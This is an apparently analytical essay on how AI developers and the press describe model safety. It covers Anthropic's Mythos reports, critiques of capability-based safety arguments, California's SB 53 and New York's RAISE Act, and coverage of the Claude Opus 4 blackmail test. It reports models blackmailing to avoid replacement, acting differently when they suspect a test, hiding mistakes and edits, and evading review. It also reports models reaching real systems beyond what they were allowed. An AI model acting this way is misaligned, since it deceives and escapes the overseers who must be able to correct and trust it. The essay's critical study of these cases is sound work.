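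In its summary of findings, Anthropic says that in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. This figure depends on what counts as a transcript. It is the share of conversations in which the researchers found unspoken suspicion, and each investigation could contain many conversations. They found such suspicion in a majority of full investigations, although Anthropic thinks this may be partly because some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test. In real coding sessions, they found signs of suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 model turns, or 0.3%.

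To check whether the model behaved differently when it suspected a test, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing one and reran the audit on an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of an unaltered Opus 4.6.

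Santos-Grueiro's experiment, in which a small model behaved well only when told in the prompt that it was being tested, didn't establish whether any commercial model behaves similarly. The suppression experiment suggests that Mythos Preview does, to a modest degree. It also shows how evidence from inside a model can help when behaviour alone can't settle the question. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only under test, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests, where the model worked with real tools. The outside partner that tested for sabotage found that Mythos Preview, when asked, could distinguish the partner's tests from real use 78% of the time. The partner said that its finding of no unprompted sabotage "should therefore be interpreted cautiously".

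Anthropic responds to this problem mainly by relying on records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. This is sensible, and it is how the company found the worst incidents. But it also means a developer may learn how a model really behaves only after giving it real work.

### How the wording changed between documents

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Mythos Preview's alignment in the system card than in the risk report. In the card, it writes that the model *is* the best aligned. In the risk report, it writes that the model "appears to be" the best aligned, and that Anthropic has only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt the kinds of harm under study.

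A model can pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic has released and still pose a "very low" risk, because the first description compares it with other models and the second gives its absolute level of risk. But the comparison alone would probably alarm a reader whom the "very low" rating alone would reassure.

"Very low" also covers less than "overall risk" suggests. The risk report covers harm the model might cause through its own misaligned actions, such as undermining safety research or planting flaws in code. It excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. It also excludes risks from customers' use of the model, because so few customers had access. Anthropic states these limits in the body of the report, and the system card gives separate conclusions about weapons. But the "overall risk assessment" row in the report's summary table contains only the short verdict.

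Anthropic narrowed one of its reassurances three days after publishing it. On 7 April, it wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". On 10 April, it changed this to an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview. The new wording is much weaker because it doesn't cover failures that nobody has found yet. Anthropic recorded the change at the front of the report, but people who had read the first version would have had no reason to look at it again.

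When Anthropic publicly launched Project Glasswing, it instead emphasized that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and argued that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable to defenders. Some press coverage also focused on cybersecurity. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a leaked company blog post warning of models that could outpace defenders. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people.

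That coverage was reasonable, because cybersecurity was the main reason for the restricted release. But it could easily mislead readers into thinking that Anthropic withheld the model because it was misaligned, or that a well-aligned model would have been safe to release. A perfectly obedient model would be at least as useful to a criminal who got hold of it.

### Candour or reassurance

Anthropic's statement that the model is both its best aligned and its most risky can be read as unusually candid. The company could truthfully have announced only the first half, but it put the second in the opening paragraph of its alignment assessment and described embarrassing incidents in detail. It admitted that its first review had missed the worst behaviour, and that it had not understood the level of risk when it began using the model. It also urged its partners not to use the model where reckless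 actions could do hard-to-reverse damage. A company interested only in reassuring people would be unlikely to write that it finds it "alarming" how fast the industry is moving towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms.

A more sceptical reader could say that the headline reassures people more than the findings allow. "Best-aligned" is easy to repeat, while the claim about risk needs a story about mountaineers to make sense. The "best-aligned" claim also rests partly on tests that failed to predict the worst incidents, and on counting better refusals as better alignment. The comparison with a skilled guide is flattering because it presents the extra danger as a side effect of excellence. Early versions of the model sometimes hid their mistakes, which a careful guide wouldn't do.

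Both readings have merit, but the sceptical one applies better to the phrase "best-aligned" than to the card as a whole. Most of the evidence against the headline claim comes from Anthropic itself, and the qualification is only two sentences away. The phrase is misleading mainly when quoted alone. Anthropic could have made that misreading less likely by writing that the model "misbehaved less often in our tests than any earlier model, but could do more damage when it did".

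### Later models

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has extra filters that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant filters removed. The two have the same weights, so their underlying alignment should be about the same, but Fable 5 is much harder to misuse. This shows that alignment and misuse resistance are different properties.

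Anthropic did not claim a new record for alignment this time. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models described Mythos 5 as "slightly behind Mythos Preview" and roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, a model released between them. In its launch post, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", but did not mention in that paragraph that an earlier model had done better. The post also counted helping users with misuse as misaligned behaviour, so it still combined the two properties that the pair of models separates.

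The June card's summary says that alignment risk "remains" low, though general release had created new ways for harm to arise. Anthropic added two dangers to its list, that the model might undermine research at other AI developers and that it might undermine decisions in major governments. In the formula, releasing Fable 5 to the public increased *n* even if *r* stayed the same. Anthropic had called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", and the summary doesn't make clear whether "low" meant a higher level of risk.

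The summary does separate the properties better than the Mythos Preview card did. It gives separate verdicts on overall risk, harmful requests, attacks on agents and alignment, so readers with different concerns can find the result that matters to them. For example, Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, but its responses to users who discussed suicide had become worse in some respects.

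The detailed chapters separate alignment, safety and reliability less clearly. The alignment assessment still includes tests of whether the model invents facts or cooperates with misuse. Anthropic also reports that the model once tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Anthropic lists this among the ways the model falls short of human researchers, as if it were a lack of skill, although it looks much more like misalignment.

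## Reports that rule out catastrophic risk, and California's ban on false ones

Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview covered how often the model misbehaves and how much damage that could do. Developers also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. California has banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk since January 2026, so a developer that makes this argument badly could be fined.

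### The argument from test scores

A developer first tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, breaking into computers or doing AI research without people. The developer then compares the results with a threshold, usually one from its own safety policy. If the results are below the threshold, the developer concludes that it can release the model without its strongest safeguards.

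"Safe" in this sense depends only on what the model can do, so a primitive model such as GPT-2 would qualify even if it never refused a request. A very unreliable model may also qualify, because frequent mistakes make it more likely to fall below the threshold. A finding that a model poses little catastrophic risk therefore does not show whether its answers are accurate or its goals are good.

The argument can fail if the tests didn't draw out everything the model can do, a problem researchers call poor elicitation. It can also fail if the developer never said what score would have stopped the release, or never explained why a model scoring just below that threshold would be of little use to a criminal.

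Users can often elicit a higher score from a model than its testers did, by giving it more tools or more attempts. Let *m* be the score the developer measured, *a* the best score a skilled and patient user could get from the same model, and *T* the threshold. The developer wants to show that *a* < *T*, but has only observed that *m* < *T*. If *g* is the largest plausible gap between *a* and *m*, the test rules out the ability only when *m* + *g* < *T*.

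Extra attempts alone can make the gap large. A model that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used this argument. The main complaint is that the companies published test results and a reassuring conclusion but usually did not explain how they reached that conclusion from the results.

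OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, is the clearest example. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological weapons, which would have put them above its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI did not explain why it still placed o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

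OpenAI may have had a good reason. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than guiding a beginner through it, so a model could beat experts on these tests and still be of little practical help. In that case, the tests could have ruled out danger only if o3 had failed them. Since it passed, OpenAI needed other evidence for its conclusion.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, the problem was elicitation. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests and its predecessor scored 0.21. METR, the independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. Changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. If Anthropic's tests underestimated Claude 3.7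 Sonnet by the same amount, its true score was about 0.54, and the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of, say, 0.4. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's but did not explain the gap.

Anthropic also stopped mentioning a weakness in one of its biology tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said the test was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models a few months later, it said only that they scored below the threshold. It also repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it had not ruled out dangerous abilities in Opus 4, so the comparison doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 lacked them.

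Other companies had similar trouble. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles but did not say what percentage would have been sufficient, although its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them.

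Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The critique also doesn't show that any of the models was dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking ability and that DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest the same of its model. Stein-Perlman argues that the published evidence did not support the companies' conclusions, which could be true even if every conclusion was right. Companies have a fair reason to keep some biological test material private, but they could state what score would change a decision without helping criminals.

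The companies don't appear to have replied directly. One reader of Stein-Perlman's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no reason why companies would explain their results as the essay asks, and dismissed the reports as virtue signalling for the public and shareholders. The reader also pointed out that outsiders can check many of the findings by testing the public models. This limits what a company can misreport without being caught, except about models it uses only internally.

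Practice has improved in some ways. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes how it checked whether its tests of GPT-5 had produced misleadingly low scores. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR concluded that this was unlikely, though the same review found many cases of cheating.

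For biology, OpenAI has largely stopped arguing that its models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI treats the model, "like other recent models", as having High capability in biology and releases it with matching safeguards. The case for release then depends on whether those safeguards work, which is a question of misuse resistance. A reader told only that OpenAI judged both o3 and a newer model safe enough to release would not know that the reason had changed.

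### Anthropic's reports on automated research

Anthropic still bases its conclusion about automated AI research on what its models can't do. The concern is that models will do so much of the work of building their successors that progress outpaces people's ability to test and control it. This is the only one of the companies' conclusions that outsiders have reviewed in detail, and they have done so twice.

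The first review covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any major field.

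Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out a chain of numbered claims and covered two unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of the more capable one, "Model 2", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

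SiliconANGLE calls the document an "AI alignment report", although it also covers weapons and the pace of research. The article describes AI models that tamper with an organization's systems as "smaller hazards". Anthropic's argument about misalignment is explicitly about catastrophic harm, so a reader of the article could mistakenly think that the company had raised its estimate of a minor risk.

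Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight ways it lists for a misaligned model to cause catastrophe cover enough of the danger. Mowshowitz rejects this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The list covers damage that a model does on purpose and excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz argues that the incidents at OpenAI that led to the breach of Hugging Face mostly involved incidental harm, which such a list can miss. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble quickly. In one set of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Even so, Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" and credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it could have kept quiet.

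Anthropic set a numerical threshold for AI's effect on research, as Stein-Perlman had asked. It would treat the effect as a warning sign once it saw "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the pace before AI began to help. In August it said that this had not happened, though it was less confident than before. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". But Anthropic also wrote there that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

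METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The suggestion is reasonable, because 1.97 and 2 differ by only 1.5% and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, the date Anthropic's report covered. But it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning that research has sped up a lot, and crossing it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

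METR published a separate estimate the same day in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main analysis, based on a composite of many benchmarks, gave a factor of about 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures describe October, so they can't prove that the August report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it. They also cover only well-specified tasks, but the summary of an Associated Press story published as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out that limit and says that Anthropic is developing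 its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, reported sharing many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

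Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic itself said so on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

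### What California bans

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists what the model must be doing for the incident to count:

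- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the damage, and neither do lawful activities of the federal government.

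California's law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, and may not make such statements about whether they are following it. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that a system card can serve as one of the reports the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk in these reports and say whether outside evaluators took part. Conclusions of the kind Stein-Perlman criticised now often appear in documents that the law regulates.

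A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone doesn't protect a company that ignored obvious flaws in its tests. An amendment added this exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

Unlike advertising law, SB 53 does not require developers to have adequate evidence for their claims, so a statement breaks the ban only if it is false or misleading. METR judged that the February report reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Such a claim could fail the FTC's test if it appeared in an advertisement and still comply with SB 53. The attorney general could argue that presenting weak evidence as conclusive is misleading, but no court appears to have decided this.

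The August report is harder to classify. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate, and METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic would have a good claim to the exemption. But the private version included an important doubt that the public version omitted. The law lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, so a regulator would have to decide whether removing the doubt protected such information or only made the conclusion look firmer.

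Some people worry that the ban will make companies say less about catastrophic risk, since a company that never mentions the subject can't misstate it. This worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, but less so for formal reports, because large developers have to publish their assessments.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the version the legislature first passed prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents the act required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026.

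New York's amended act is much closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of all frontier developers. Davis Polk reports that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The original wording would have required New York to prove that a company knew its statement was false, but under the new wording a company could be liable for a careless statement, because such a statement is unlikely to be reasonable.

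Penalties in New York can be higher. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might eventually specify what a risk assessment must contain, which neither state's ban on false statements does.

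### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

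The missing safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do, rather than to block criminals from misusing it. A developer might reasonably require them for a model that is good at hacking, because a misaligned model with that ability could do more damage. OpenAI's full system card describes other protections, such as letting users choose which websites the model can reach, but these address different problems, including leaked passwords and hidden instructions on web pages.

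OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Fortune reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

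The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI's rule required safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, or only for those that also had long-range autonomy. If High capability was enough, OpenAI broke the rule. If autonomy was also required, OpenAI had to show only that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it, which takes another argument from inability, with all the problems Stein-Perlman identified. OpenAI made this harder to argue by advertising "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution" in its introduction to the model. However, the same passage says that people can steer the model while it works, so "long-running" need not mean that it can work without them.

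OpenAI has been open about the ambiguity, which supports its claim to have acted in good faith but also reveals a weakness in the law. Each company writes its own framework and can decide what any unclear wording means on the day it releases a model, when it has most to gain from a lenient reading. Advertising law holds a seller to every reasonable reading of a claim, but it is not settled whether SB 53 does the same for frameworks.

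The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to do what it had promised, which did not require showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was misaligned or had hurt anyone. A reader who concluded from the headline that the model was dangerous would have gone beyond the allegation. Similarly, if OpenAI's reading of its framework is correct, the model complied with it, but that wouldn't prove the model safe. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action, and the Midas Project can't itself sue under SB 53.

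### Kinds of safety the law leaves out

Most of what customers mean by "safe" falls outside SB 53. The statements below are invented, but developers make similar ones:

| Statement by a large developer | Does SB 53's ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk from this model is very low" | Yes |
| "We followed our safety framework" | Yes |
| "This model can't help anyone make a biological weapon" | Yes |
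| "This model has no dangerous goals" | Probably, as far as it implies that the model won't escape control and cause a catastrophe |
| "This model refuses 98% of harmful requests" | Only if it says something material about catastrophic risk |
| "This chatbot is safe for teenagers" | No |
| "You can rely on its medical advice" | No |

The single-incident limit excludes a lot of serious harm. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice that killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would presumably count as 60 incidents rather than one catastrophe. The list of conduct excludes more, because a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A claim that a model won't help human hackers could therefore be false without breaking the ban, even if hackers closely supervised the model while using it to do billions of dollars of damage.

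California's law covers misalignment only in extreme cases. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was misaligned in the everyday sense when it hid its unauthorized edits from a file's change history, but California probably would not require Anthropic to report this.

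These limits are defensible in a law about catastrophes, since a broader ban would duplicate consumer protection law. But they are easy to miss because journalists often call SB 53 California's "AI safety law". A company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot complies with that law, and a parent could think the state had checked how the chatbot talks to children. A parent misled this way would have to seek a remedy under consumer law, as Florida has done over ChatGPT.

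## News coverage of the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

California's reporting rule for deceptive models doesn't apply when a developer designed a test to provoke the deception. News reports often distinguish less clearly between provoked and unprovoked deception. In May 2025 many outlets reported that Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, had tried to blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. The engineer was fictional and the model had only two options, but some headlines made the test sound like a real event. A year later, journalists had to explain a different kind of failure when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had interfered with real organizations' systems.

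### The test and its follow-up

Anthropic described the test in three paragraphs of the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

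The model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. Anthropic reported a higher rate, without giving a figure, when the emails implied that the new system had different values. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

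Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". That seems to contradict the 84%, but the figure is a conditional rate:

P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

The test measured only how often the model commits blackmail once it is in such a situation, and the rate was 84%. If an agent met a situation like this once in a million tasks and never blackmailed anyone otherwise, it would commit blackmail less than once in a million tasks. The real frequency of such situations is unknown and depends on how companies use the model. A company makes them more likely if it lets an agent read everyone's email and tells it to reach a goal by any means.

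Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4. It judged the model's overall tendency to misbehave comparable to that of earlier models, although extreme acts of self-preservation were more common. Many of its most worrying results were unrelated to blackmail. Early versions of the model followed harmful instructions too readily, even planning terrorist attacks when asked. This is mainly a failure of misuse resistance, and Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before release.

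The software developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's June 2025 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, covered 16 models from several developers. In the main blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers saw this consistency as a sign of "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. The researchers also acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They knew of no instance of this behavior in real use.

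### What the headlines left out

Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) makes clear with its last two words that no real person was threatened. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, reads like a general rule about how the product behaves. The BBC's opening sentence added that the behaviour had emerged in testing and that the model was only "sometimes willing" to do it. But it described the targets as "engineers who say they will remove it", which sounds like Anthropic's own staff.

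In its headline, Fortune (2025) presented the test as a real event, reporting that the model had "threatened to reveal engineer's affair". The engineer and the affair were fictional, as Fortune explained in the summary beneath, but many people see only the headline.

PC Gamer reported in its headline that Claude "will resort to blackmail" in 84% of "rollouts", without giving the conditions under which that rate was measured. In AI research, a rollout is one run of a test, but the word ordinarily means the launch of a product. In the article, PC Gamer acknowledged that the figure "requires context" and provided some.

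According to the same headline, the model also engages in strategic deception more than any other leading model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had reached that conclusion about an early version, mostly by instructing it to pursue a goal "at any cost", and advised against deploying that version. Anthropic attributed the result largely, but not entirely, to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which Anthropic later reduced. A reader of the headline would have thought Apollo was describing the released model.

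What a rate measures can also change as people retell a story. In 2026 The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude Opus 4 had shown blackmail and other misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios" before its release. The 96% comes from the follow-up, which Anthropic published after the release, and is the share of runs of one scenario in which the model misbehaved. Misbehavior in 96% of all tested scenarios would be much more alarming.

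Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made the subtler mistake of describing a tendency as an ability. Almost any chatbot is able to write a threatening email, and the test was about whether the model would choose to send one. Some other reports said Anthropic had released the model under its "Level 3" safeguards because of the blackmail result. Axios correctly explained that the rating was largely about whether the model could help people make nuclear and biological weapons. As with some later coverage of Mythos Preview, a reader could easily have mistaken a risk of misuse for evidence of bad goals.

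The alarmed coverage was right that nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, that it did so more often than its predecessors, and that companies give AI assistants access to their email. Goldman (2025) argued in the Fortune column *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that people should both hear about such behaviour and understand what it means. Fortune's own headline four days earlier had done much more to publicise the behaviour than to explain it. A handful of headlines is too small a sample to show how common each mistake was across the press.

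### Role-play or a real warning

Some people think the model was only playing a part that the researchers had written for it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) give a careful version of this argument in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and they say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously. An AI is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

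A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This caused great excitement, but researchers had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" used 16 signs just to beg for an orange.

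Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often repeats these errors. It relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and doesn't define what would count as scheming. It also describes models as if they had human motives. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and lied to the worker to get past a test that blocks bots. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

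They object that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off its alternatives. It therefore showed that the model can produce blackmail, but gave little evidence of how often it would do so in less contrived circumstances. They compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage is no evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the plots. They consider many findings about scheming formally equivalent to a model wavering between conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

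This is a good reason not to treat 84% as a forecast. The figure is more than an anecdote because Anthropic ran the test many times, but the runs all used much the same scenario. It shows how consistently the model responds to that scenario, not how it would respond to others.

Summerfield and colleagues also answer several likely objections. One is that a single example is enough when the worst case is terrible. They reply that one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They grant that because AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do, a study that waits for every possible control could become obsolete. They also accept that a model able to scheme but with no tendency to do so would be dangerous. But they think it would be less dangerous than a model with both the ability and the tendency, because people could tell a fully compliant model what to do.

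The comparison with an actor is least convincing for agents, because an agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats. Anthropic's follow-up also contains some evidence against the role-play explanation. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether its situation was real, it committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model that was only playing a villain would presumably have committed blackmail more often in the runs where it stated that it was in a test. But this is only a correlation, and it depends on the model's own account of what it believed.

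Anthropic's later explanation partly supports the role-play reading. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The system card had described a similar case, in which an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because it had learned from the published transcripts. If Anthropic's explanation is right, later models could learn the behaviour partly from lurid stories about blackmailing AI.

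Gulf News also reported Anthropic's claim that it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog refers more cautiously to "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. Even a perfect score on those tests would now be weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, since a newer model may well recognize the famous scenario.

Anthropic designed the test, ran it and wrote the account that reporters relied on, so readers have reason to question how it framed the result. The story could be marketing, since a tale about a cunning model advertises a powerful one, but a company's motive for publishing a finding doesn't determine whether the finding is true. Parts of the system card were also poor advertising, such as Apollo's advice against deploying the early version and the finding that the final model was bad at hiding harmful actions even when Anthropic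 told it to be subtle.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. These were both tests and incidents, and Axios' headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), conveyed both.

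Chan (2026) reported the same disclosure for Fortune under a more dramatic headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The rest of the headline, about hacking three companies, was fair, but Claude had not broken out of anything. The metaphor better suits OpenAI's earlier incident, in which models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from their test environment before the breach of Hugging Face.

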